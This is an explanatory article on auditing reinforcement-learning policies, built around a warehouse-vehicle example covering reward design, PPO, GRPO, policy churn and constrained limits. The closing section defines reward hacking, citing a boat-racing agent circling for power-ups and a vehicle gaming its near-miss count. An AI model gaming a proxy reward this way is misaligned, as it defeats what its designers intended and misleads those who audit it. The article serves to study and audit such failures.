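# Auditing reinforcement learning policies: how reward changes behaviour, and why that behaviour is hard to trace and certify

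## Policies, rewards and what an audit checks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, programs that play Go and poker, trading systems and large language models. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps what the program observes to an action, or to probabilities over the possible actions. An audit uses evidence to check whether a policy meets a stated standard. This is hard because engineers don't write the policy themselves. Training forms it through many small adjustments, often millions, each made to raise a score.

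### A vehicle at a crossing

A driverless vehicle carries goods along a warehouse aisle towards a crossing with a side aisle. Every second, its controller reads the vehicle's speed, the distance to the crossing, and a scanner signal of "clear" or "occupied" for the side aisle. The vehicle then drives on or slows down. The controller is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The situation at a given second is the state, and driving on and slowing down are the actions. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number given by a reward function. In this example, the designers set the reward at 10 for reaching the loading bay beyond the crossing, −50 for hitting somebody, and 0 for every other second. An episode is one trip, which ends at the loading bay or in a collision.

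The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards are usually discounted, meaning that each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, if the vehicle drives on and reaches the bay two steps later, the return is 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. If it slows down and arrives after four steps, the return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. Driving on therefore gives the higher return in an empty warehouse.

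Now suppose that somebody steps out of the side aisle with probability q, and that a vehicle at full speed hits them one step after the decision while a slow one always stops in time. Driving on has an average return of 8.1 × (1 − q) − 45q, which stays above the 6.6 for slowing down as long as q is below about 2.9 per cent, or one in 35. The policy with the highest average return drives on whenever the risk is below that threshold, because the rewards penalise hitting people but do not forbid it. No designer chose the threshold, which follows from the rewards of 10 and −50, the discount factor of 0.9 and the extra time that slowing down takes.

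The standard formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of five parts:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of states, 𝒜 the set of actions, p the probability of each next state given the present state and action, r the reward function and γ the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. Training looks for parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the policy π, that make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

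$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all the episodes the policy could generate, weighted by their probability. This average can be high even when some episodes are terrible, as in the earlier vehicle calculation.

The discount factor, γ, matters to an auditor because it determines how far ahead consequences count. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, explains that it keeps the return finite when an episode has no end and gives more weight to early rewards. Murphy also interprets it as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With steps of a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. The warehouse vehicle, with one-second steps and a γ of 0.9, has a horizon of about ten seconds. A traffic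 jam that it causes a minute later counts towards the return at less than 0.2 per cent of its undiscounted value.

The model leaves out two complications that matter later. First, the vehicle does not observe the full state. Its scanner cannot see behind a rack, so an empty side aisle and one with a person hidden from view can produce identical readings. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing, and the fuller model that allows for it is the partially observable Markov decision process. A policy without memory has to treat the two situations alike, however well it is trained. Second, the transition probabilities p are usually unknown. If the designers knew them and there were few states, they could compute the best policy directly. In practice they estimate the average in the formula from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy, and states that the rollouts seldom reach contribute little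 to the estimate.

### What a neural network changes

A policy fits in a table if the description of the world is coarse enough. Three speeds, four distance bands and two scanner signals make 24 rows, each with an action, and an auditor could read the whole table in a few minutes. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which accepts exact speeds and distances, or camera images, and computes an action even for inputs that did not occur in training. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is small by current standards. A network of that shape with the vehicle's three inputs and two actions has 4,546 parameters. No single parameter encodes a rule such as "slow down when the side aisle is occupied". Many parameters jointly determine the action in any one state, and the same parameters also affect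 the action in other states. Liu therefore calls a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training, "an opaque function from observations to actions".

Neither the return nor a plausible summary of behaviour makes up for the missing rules. Two policies can earn the same return and still act differently in the same state, and policies with similar summaries can also behave differently. Liu trained eight networks on each of two small control tasks. The networks differed in their seeds, the numbers that start a training run's random number generators. Liu then turned each network's logged actions into a set of rules of the form "in this condition, take this action". The rule sets overlapped substantially, with pairs scoring 0.56 on a scale from 0 (no shared rules) to 1 (identical sets). Yet on fresh states the networks chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time,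 a rate Liu could not distinguish from chance. The tasks were toy benchmarks and the rules depended on one particular way of dividing states into bins, so the figure will not carry over to other systems.

Supervised learning also produces parameters that nobody can read, but its training data are fixed. An image classifier learns from a collection of labelled pictures that stays the same however badly the classifier performs, and an auditor can open the collection, count what it contains and look for gaps. The vehicle's data come from crossings it approached under its policy at the time, so changes to the policy also change the data. If early updates push the policy towards slowing down, later rollouts contain few fast crossings, and training then has little evidence about what fast crossings lead to. The reward also carries less information than a label, because it scores the action taken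 without showing which action would have been best. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that systems that learn from interaction have no well-defined, curated dataset that auditors can inspect for bias and irregularities. Offline reinforcement learning is a partial exception because it trains on a fixed log of past decisions, though some policy still had to produce the log.

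A language model fits the same definitions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition as appending that token to the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the size of the vocabulary, and so the number of possible actions at each step, between 32,000 and 128,000. The model needs no separate policy network, since it already outputs a probability for every possible next token. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, and then a single score from either a check on the final answer or a reward model, which is another network that developers commonly train on human preferences. Developers usually set γ to 1 because responses are finite. Transitions are simpler than in the warehouse because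 appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness within a response comes from the policy. In a conversation, the environment also adds randomness, because it includes the user's replies.

### Frozen policies and continuing learners

In Murphy's general model of an agent, the agent updates an internal state at each step and passes it to the policy. This state is a running summary of what the agent has observed. A learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters more slowly. A policy is frozen if its parameters no longer change once it is in use. A continuing learner keeps updating them from the rewards it collects during use.

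Freezing a policy means that the function examined in March is the function in use in June. But if the vehicle's internal state covers the last ten seconds, the vehicle can behave differently even when its current readings are the same. It may slow down at a crossing where the scanner has just picked up a person, then drive through the same crossing an hour later. An auditor who wants to reproduce a decision therefore needs the history as well as the checkpoint. The surroundings can also change, for example when the warehouse adds racks or a night shift.

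A system that keeps learning after release has no fixed policy for an audit to examine. Verma and colleagues illustrate the risk with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its exchanges with users, some of them malicious. It began to post racist and anti-Semitic messages within 24 hours and went offline shortly afterwards. The example concerns learning in use generally, whatever the training method, but it shows that an assessment made before release could have been out of date within a day.

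### What an audit is

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation" of a process, system or organisation, typically against standards set in advance. These standards have to be specific enough to test. "The vehicle drives safely" first has to be translated into statements that an auditor can compare with what the vehicle does, such as "the vehicle slows down whenever the scanner reports the side aisle as occupied".

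*Can AI be Auditable?* defines auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo such an evaluation, including the documents, logs and access that an outsider needs. The chapter separates auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. The distinction is useful because people can understand a rule without seeing its effects. In one of the chapter's cases, the Dutch agency for student finance selected students for checks on their grants from 2012 to 2023 with a simple rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Anybody could have understood the rule, and its three factors looked neutral. External auditors established that it discriminated indirectly, particularly against students with a non-European migration background,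 only after they obtained the agency's data. The government apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation. A neural policy has no readable rule, so auditing one depends more on records and tests.

Verma and colleagues count traceability among the components of auditability. For a learned policy, traceability means that an auditor can follow a behaviour back through the recorded decisions to the data, rewards and updates that produced it. Certification is narrower and comes at the end of the process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards but does not issue certificates, describes certification on its *conformity assessment* page as written assurance by an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate therefore covers only the requirements it names, and a policy can meet all of them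 and still behave badly in ways they don't cover.

Audits also differ in how much the auditors accept without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as the maker's claim that the vehicle's checkpoint came from a named training run. Evaluation measures or analyses a system's properties, such as how often the vehicle brakes too late. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors assume less and check more for themselves, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as honest error. The choice of level is becoming a practical matter because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026,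 as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can read what the policy does directly from the 24-row table. With a network, the auditor has to run it in chosen states, describe its responses in some simpler form, or prove something about the function mathematically, and each method covers only part of the set of states. A record of past behaviour helps if it is genuine, and Liu's protocol can check part of that. It links log entries cryptographically, so that later alterations show up, and re-executes the recorded actions to see whether the environment responds as it did before. A successful check confirms that the log matches what ran. Liu states explicitly that the protocol does not explain any decision and cannot show that the person who kept the record was honest.

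An auditor also needs to know how the policy came to behave as it does. Suppose two vehicles both slow down at every busy crossing in a test. One responds to the scanner. The other slows down at a certain distance whatever the scanner reports, because every crossing in its training runs was busy. The auditor cannot distinguish them from the test results, but a training record with no empty crossings would show that the vehicle should also be tested at one. The record has to cover the training process itself because, as Liu points out, replaying recorded transitions does not recover the sequence of parameters, the gradients (the calculated directions of each update) or the state of the random number generators.

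*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an assessment made at a single time can quickly become outdated, and this happens differently for frozen policies and those that keep learning. Suppose the vehicle moves to a busier warehouse, where somebody steps out at one crossing in ten instead of one in a hundred. A frozen policy that learned to drive on at the old risk will keep driving on, although slowing down now has a far higher return. A policy that keeps learning may come to slow down, but it would learn to do so by receiving the −50 rewards.

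## How reward changes a policy, one update at a time

Training repeats the same loop many times. The vehicle drives under its current policy while the training program records each observation, action and reward. For each action, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed and estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. It then updates the parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The vehicle then drives again under the updated policy.

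The program can score only the actions the vehicle took, so training needs exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. A policy that outputs probabilities explores whenever the vehicle takes a less probable action, but this becomes rarer as training makes one action dominant. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore include an optional entropy bonus in the training objective. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions.

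### Three trips through one crossing

The simplest rule for the update is REINFORCE, which Williams proposed in 1992. Written as a change to the parameters after N recorded steps, the rule that Schulman and colleagues start from is:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the probability of the action taken. The program multiplies this gradient by the advantage Â, averages over the recorded steps, multiplies the average by the learning rate α, and adds the result to the parameters. The simplest form of REINFORCE uses the return instead of the advantage.

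Suppose the vehicle's policy at one crossing consists of two numbers, called logits, one for driving on and one for slowing down. A softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With both logits at 0, each action has a probability of 0.50. The learning rate is 0.5. To keep the figures small, an uneventful drive through the crossing now returns +1 and a near miss returns −10.

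For this policy, the gradient is 1 − p on the logit of the action taken and −(1 − p) on the other logit, where p is the probability of the action taken. After an uneventful first trip, the update adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the logit for driving on and subtracts 0.25 from the logit for slowing down. This makes the gap between them 0.5 and the probability of driving on 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. Another uneventful trip widens the gap by 0.38 and raises the probability to 0.71. Then the vehicle drives on and has a near miss. The update changes the gap by −10 × 0.294, from 0.88 to −2.06, and lowers the probability to 0.11.

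| Probability of driving on | Near miss last | Near miss first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one trip | 0.62 | 0.007 |
| After two trips | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| After three trips | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The near miss outweighs both good trips because its reward is ten times as large. With a penalty of −5, the probability would have dropped only to 0.36. The designers may have picked −10 as "a large penalty", but the number also determines how far a single event moves the policy.

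The same three events in a different order leave the policy at 0.05 instead of 0.11. That order is also very unlikely, because after an initial near miss the vehicle would drive on at both of the next two crossings only about once in 8,400 attempts, compared with 44 per cent of the time after a good first trip. A real learner whose first trip went badly would mostly slow down and record different data, which makes it harder to attribute its behaviour to particular events.

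Using raw returns also makes the updates noisy. Suppose that driving on always returns +1 and slowing down always returns +0.8. If the probabilities start even, one trip on which the vehicle slows down raises the probability of slowing down to 0.60 because the return is positive, even though slowing down is the worse action. If the program first subtracts a baseline of 0.9, the average return, slowing down has an advantage of −0.1 and its probability falls to 0.49. The baseline removes noise without changing the average update over the two actions, which moves the gap by 0.05 in favour of driving on in both cases.

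### Which action earned the reward

A real trip passes several crossings. Suppose the vehicle slows down at the first, drives on at the second and third, and has a near miss at the third. With one return of −10 for the whole trip, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all three actions, including the sensible one at the first crossing. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment, and a single total doesn't provide enough information to do it. The errors tend to cancel over many trips, because the vehicle also slows down at the first crossing on trips that go well, but each update still contains them.

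Many methods reduce the problem with a second network, the critic, which estimates the average return V(s) from state s under the present policy. Schulman and colleagues use a calculation called generalised advantage estimation, which compares successive estimates:

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

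Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.7 at the second crossing and 0.8 at the third, one step later, γ is 0.9, and the near miss ends the episode. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.02, at the second crossing, and −10 − 0.8, or −10.8, at the third. With λ at 0, the near miss counts only against the decision at the third crossing. With λ at 1, it counts almost as heavily against the decision at the second, which has an advantage of 0.02 − 0.9 × 10.8, or −9.7. A low λ works well if the critic is accurate, while a high λ needs enough trips for random variation to average out. The logged rewards are identical in both cases, so an auditor who wants to know which decision an update penalised also needs λ and the critic's estimates at the time.

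### What PPO limits and what it leaves free

The REINFORCE gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data. Engineers would like to use each batch for several updates, because collecting data is slow, but Schulman and colleagues found that this often produced destructively large changes. Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps track of a probability ratio r, which is the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. It then maximises:

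$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\left(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε at 0.2 and an old probability of 0.50, raising the probability past 0.60 after a good outcome from driving on does not improve the objective further, and neither does lowering it below 0.40 after a bad outcome. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping applies only where the objective would otherwise improve, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If other samples have pushed a good action's probability down to 0.30, that action keeps its full gradient and helps raise the probability again.

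Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO with ε at 0.2 scored 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39, because training went very badly on one task.

However, the ratio can still leave the range, because clipping only removes the incentive to move it further out. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the ratio is exactly 1 before the first step on a new batch, so that step is the same as without clipping. In the vehicle example, one PPO step with the same learning rate and an advantage of −10 would still take the probability from 0.71 to 0.11, giving a ratio of 0.16, far below the lower limit of 0.8. After that, the near miss has a gradient of zero, so it neither lowers the probability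 further nor restores it.

Large ratios are common in practice. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid and found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping range. The mean KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, still stayed small. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its tasks, although the clipping range had an upper limit of 1.2. At a ratio of 4, a policy that chose an action one time in ten now chooses it four times in ten. The mean divergence can therefore be small even when behaviour has changed a great deal in a few states.

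Clipping also affects which samples contribute to the update. In *KLip-PPO* (2026), it cancelled the gradient for more than half of the batch on a humanoid task. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), suppressing samples in this way can bias the update. The version of PPO analysed in that paper also stops training on a batch early if the KL divergence grows too large, which limits the average change in the policy more directly than clipping does.

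Some details of the code matter as much as the objective. Engstrom and colleagues list nine additions in a standard PPO implementation that its original description omits or barely mentions, and attribute most of PPO's advantage over an earlier method to such additions. One of them clips rewards to a preset range, often from −10 to 10. If applied directly to the rewards in the original warehouse example, this clipping would turn the −50 for hitting somebody into −10. Driving on would then have the higher average return up to a collision risk of 9 per cent, but an auditor who read only the reward function would calculate a threshold of 2.9 per cent.

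### Q-learning and greedy actions

Q-learning changes the policy indirectly. It estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The vehicle then takes the greedy action, which is the one with the highest estimate. After each step, the estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, at a learning rate α:

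$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Greedy choice alone involves no exploration, so the vehicle also takes a random action now and then. Suppose its estimates at a crossing are 6.50 for driving on and 6.60 for slowing down. It normally slows down there, but on one random try it drives on, receives no immediate reward and reaches a state whose best estimate is 9. With γ at 0.9 the target is 8.1, and with α at 0.1 the estimate for driving on rises to 6.66. This 2.5 per cent increase puts it above the estimate for slowing down, so the vehicle now drives on whenever it acts greedily in that state.

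Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table of estimates with a neural network. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and a target computed with an older copy of the network (Tang and Berseth, 2024, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*). The older copy keeps the targets steady between refreshes, but it does not limit how many greedy actions change in an update.

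A policy that converts the same estimates into probabilities changes more gradually. With a softmax over the two estimates, the probability of driving on would rise only from 0.475 to 0.515. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound on such changes in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If two sets of estimates for a state differ by at most d, and the softmax first divides them by a temperature T, the KL divergence between the resulting policies is at most 2d/T. They use the result to make separate training runs behave alike, but it also applies to the estimates before and after an update. Raising the temperature lowers this bound but makes the vehicle take inferior actions more often.

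### Groups of answers in language models

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a language model without a critic that would have to estimate the value of half-finished text. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

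If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no influence on the reward part of the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that discards these groups of answers. *Prompt replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) also reuses questions that the model gets right about half the time, because these give the largest advantages. Which questions shape a model therefore depends on what it can already do, and an auditor with the full list of training questions can tell only which ones could have influenced it.

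The basic version of GRPO assigns credit crudely, giving every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistaken step that didn't affect the result, the update reinforces that step along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step onwards. This worked better than a single score per answer, though the accuracy of the credit depends on how well the reward model scores the steps.

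GRPO keeps PPO's clipping for each token and adds a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, an earlier version of the same model. Clipping had no effect in the *DeepSeekMath* run because the run made only one update for each batch of answers. The ratio of new to old token probabilities was therefore exactly 1 whenever the program computed a gradient. The KL penalty and a very small learning rate kept the model near its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves out the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

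Neither limit preserves the variety of a model's answers. Suppose the right answer to some type of question is "yes" in 70 per cent of cases and "no" in 30 per cent, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. Supervised training would push it towards answering in those proportions. GRPO would push it towards always answering "yes", as *UpSkill* (2026) points out, because always answering "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time and matching the proportions is right only 58 per cent of the time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a related effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose entropy and response diversity fell when it was updated more times on answers from an older version of itself.

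### Policy churn

Each of these rules computes an update from a limited batch, but a network's parameters affect its output in every state. For a small learning rate α, an update on action a in state s changes the probability of another action a′ in another state s′ by approximately:

$$\Delta\log\pi(a'\mid s')\approx\alpha\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right]\hat A(s,a)$$

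*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives this for language models, where s is a problem and a is a solution. The product in brackets measures how far the two cases depend on the same parameters in the same way. It is zero in a table, where each row has its own entries, but rarely zero in a network, so an update after a near miss at a busy crossing also changes what the vehicle does at quiet ones. Changes like this, in states the update was not about, are called policy churn.

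Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how large the changes are. For each state, they add up how much probability has moved between actions:

$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\right|$$

The vehicle's drop from 0.71 to 0.11 gives a W of 0.59. For a greedy policy, W is 1 if the chosen action changed and 0 otherwise, so its average over states is the fraction of states where the greedy action changed. The researchers trained two different agents, DoubleDQN and a variant of R2D2, on 15 Atari games. They compared each network with a copy from one update earlier, using states drawn from the agent's stored experience.

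On average, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2. A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded steps, so nearly all the affected states were outside the batch. In the vehicle's 24-row table, a 9 per cent rate would change about two rows after every update. Late in training, in games where the score had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states.

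These figures surprised specialists. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10 per cent of states. Answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000, but the measured figure was about one update.

The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one part of training at a time. Churn stayed high when they held the data fixed and when they replaced the moving targets with recorded returns. It dropped sharply when they froze all but the last layer of the network, which leaves a linear model on top of fixed features. Their explanation is that churn requires both noisy updates and a non-linear network, in which each update can affect every state.

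Many switches are between actions of nearly equal value, so an agent can keep switching and still score well. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, late churn was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference, and the action chosen in critical states changed less and less often. Switches also don't simply accumulate. R2D2 policies 100 updates apart generally differed only slightly more than policies 20 updates apart. The 9 per cent figure shows that the size of an update is an unreliable guide to its effects, but for both these reasons it doesn't measure how much behaviour goes wrong.

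Churn can even be useful, because a policy that keeps changing its greedy actions tries many different actions. DoubleDQN learned well in many of the games without any random actions after the start of training. When the researchers also had it choose actions with a copy of its network that was rarely updated, its performance often collapsed. Engineers who want high scores therefore have little reason to eliminate churn during training.

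### Churn in PPO and language models

Most of this evidence comes from agents that act greedily. Schaul and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on an actor-critic agent, which trains a policy and a critic together, and found comparable churn. The churn fell to zero as the learning rate approached zero.

Tang and Berseth found churn in PPO as well. They note that PPO computes ratios only for the states in the batch, so an update can keep all of those ratios within the clipping range while pushing the ratios for other states outside it, including states just trained on in the same round. They also describe a feedback effect in which changes to the critic distort the next policy update and changes to the policy distort the critic's next targets.

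Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states during each update and penalises changes to the network's output on those states. It reduced churn and usually raised returns. For example, it raised PPO's average return on a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,000 to 4,900 when the networks were four times the standard width. But because the penalty is averaged over sampled states, it makes large changes elsewhere less likely without ruling them out at any particular crossing.

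*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) shows how churn in the critic can change an agent's route. In a small world of connected rooms, when chance pushed the agent towards the bottom room, the best policy was to continue through it. PPO's critic generalised wrongly from other states, and the policy came to avoid the bottom room altogether. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before replacing it found the better route. This is only one test environment, but the failure would be hard to spot from the rewards alone, because the agent had stopped visiting the states where experience would have corrected the critic's error.

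For language models, the closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Before training, they collected four answers to each problem from the original model, then tracked the probability of the correct ones during training. Later updates had larger effects on problems outside their batch, and correct answers to those problems became less likely. Accuracy on a single attempt rose. Yet after about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had 256 attempts at each. Clipping and the KL penalty did not prevent this. The researchers measured changes in probability and did not count switched answers, so their results are not directly comparable to the 9 per cent in Atari.

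### An audit covers one checkpoint

Training produces a long sequence of policies, and the developer has to choose which one to release. Developers commonly choose the last policy or the one with the best score in periodic tests. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied both choices on standard robot-control benchmarks and found that either can be considerably worse than the best policy produced during training. *NFQ2.0* (2025) retested candidate policies at greater length on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and found that the one with the best single test was not necessarily the best. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer chose the released policy and how many test runs that choice was based on.

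The findings of an audit apply to the checkpoint that was tested. If the developer trains for one more update after the tests, the released policy is a different function from the tested one, and nobody can tell from the size of the update how different it is. A low learning rate or a small mean KL divergence makes a large change less likely on average. An unchanged score is even weaker evidence that the policy has changed little, since the Atari agents kept switching actions after their scores had levelled off.

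An auditor can check directly how behaviour has changed by running both checkpoints on the same states and comparing their actions. Suppose the actions differ in 50 of 1,000 states. All 50 might be empty aisles where either action is safe, or some might be states in which the scanner reports "occupied" and the new policy drives on. The auditor has to look at which actions changed before deciding whether the earlier results still hold. The certification scheme should set how much change requires a new approval.

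## Why a policy can earn high reward and break the rule

A compliance rule usually sets a limit, such as "near misses on at most 1 per cent of crossings" or "never drive on when the scanner reports the side aisle as occupied". A return, however, is a sum of rewards, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for a breach. A policy that maximises its return will break a rule whenever doing so increases that return, even if training has worked as intended.

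In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that the main risks of ordinary machine learning come from a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how the task is initially specified. They write that choosing the rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy", and they want developers to document that choice. In the warehouse, developers are deciding how many near misses to accept in exchange for a faster delivery.

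### Penalties and limits

The earlier rewards were +1 for an uneventful drive through a crossing and −10 for a near miss. Suppose slowing down always earns +0.2 because it takes longer. If a fraction q of drives end in a near miss when the car doesn't slow down, driving on earns an average of (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. This is more than 0.2 until q reaches 0.8/11, or about 7.3 per cent. The best policy under these rewards therefore drives on at a crossing where one drive in 14 ends in a near miss.

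If the warehouse requires the vehicle to slow down wherever the risk exceeds 1 per cent, the designers can raise the penalty. With a penalty of P, driving on at a risk of 1 per cent earns 0.99 − 0.01P, which is less than the 0.2 earned by slowing down only when P exceeds 79. A penalty of 79 matches the rule only while the other rewards stay the same. If a new delivery contract raises the reward for an uneventful drive to +2 and the penalty is still 79, the vehicle earns more by driving on at any risk up to about 2.2 per cent.

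Large penalties also disrupt learning. In the earlier REINFORCE example, a reward of −79 for a near miss would have lowered the probability of driving on to about one in five billion instead of 0.11. The vehicle would then almost never drive on, so it would never learn which crossings are safe. The reward clipping in some PPO code would also cut the penalty from 79 back to 10.

The alternative is to keep the limit out of the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, a second function assigns costs, here 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the policy that solves:

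$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

J is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the limit. A common way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\left[J_C(\pi)-d\right]$$

The training program updates the policy as if each near miss reduced the reward by λ. It then raises λ if the measured near misses exceed the designers' limit, d, and lowers λ if they fall below d, but never below zero. Training therefore finds the penalty needed to meet the limit, so the designers don't have to specify it. When the delivery contract changes, λ rises until the policy meets the limit again.

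However, the limit applies to the average over all crossings. Suppose that 80 per cent of crossings are quiet, with a near-miss risk of 0.5 per cent, and 20 per cent are busy, with a risk of 5 per cent. A vehicle that always drives on has near misses at 1.4 per cent of crossings, and one that slows down at every busy crossing has them at 0.4 per cent. With d at 1 per cent, the policy with the highest return drives on at every quiet crossing and at 60 per cent of the busy ones, which brings its near-miss rate to exactly 1 per cent. The multiplier settles at 15, where driving on and slowing down are worth the same at a busy crossing. A near miss now has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, so driving on there is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2.

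This policy meets the limit because quiet crossings offset busy ones, yet it regularly drives into busy crossings with a one-in-20 chance of a near miss. A separate limit for busy crossings would prevent this offsetting but still allow some near misses. The program also has to estimate the average from rollouts. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 200 crossings contains no near miss 13 per cent of the time, and λ then falls although the policy is no safer. A rule against ever driving on at an occupied crossing needs something stricter than a limit on the average, such as removing that action in those states or adding a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions while the policy runs.

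### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Both approaches assume that the program counts near misses correctly. Suppose it counts one whenever the vehicle's scanner detects a person within a metre. A policy that keeps the vehicle close to the racks, where they block the scanner's view, will reduce the number of near misses recorded but may cause more of them. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. Reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy leads to poor results on what it stands in for. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

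Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. Write J₁ for the expected return under the proxy and J₂ for the expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the set of available policies contains a π and a π′ such that:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, such that changing from π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true return. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in the score can lower the true return, whatever route training takes.

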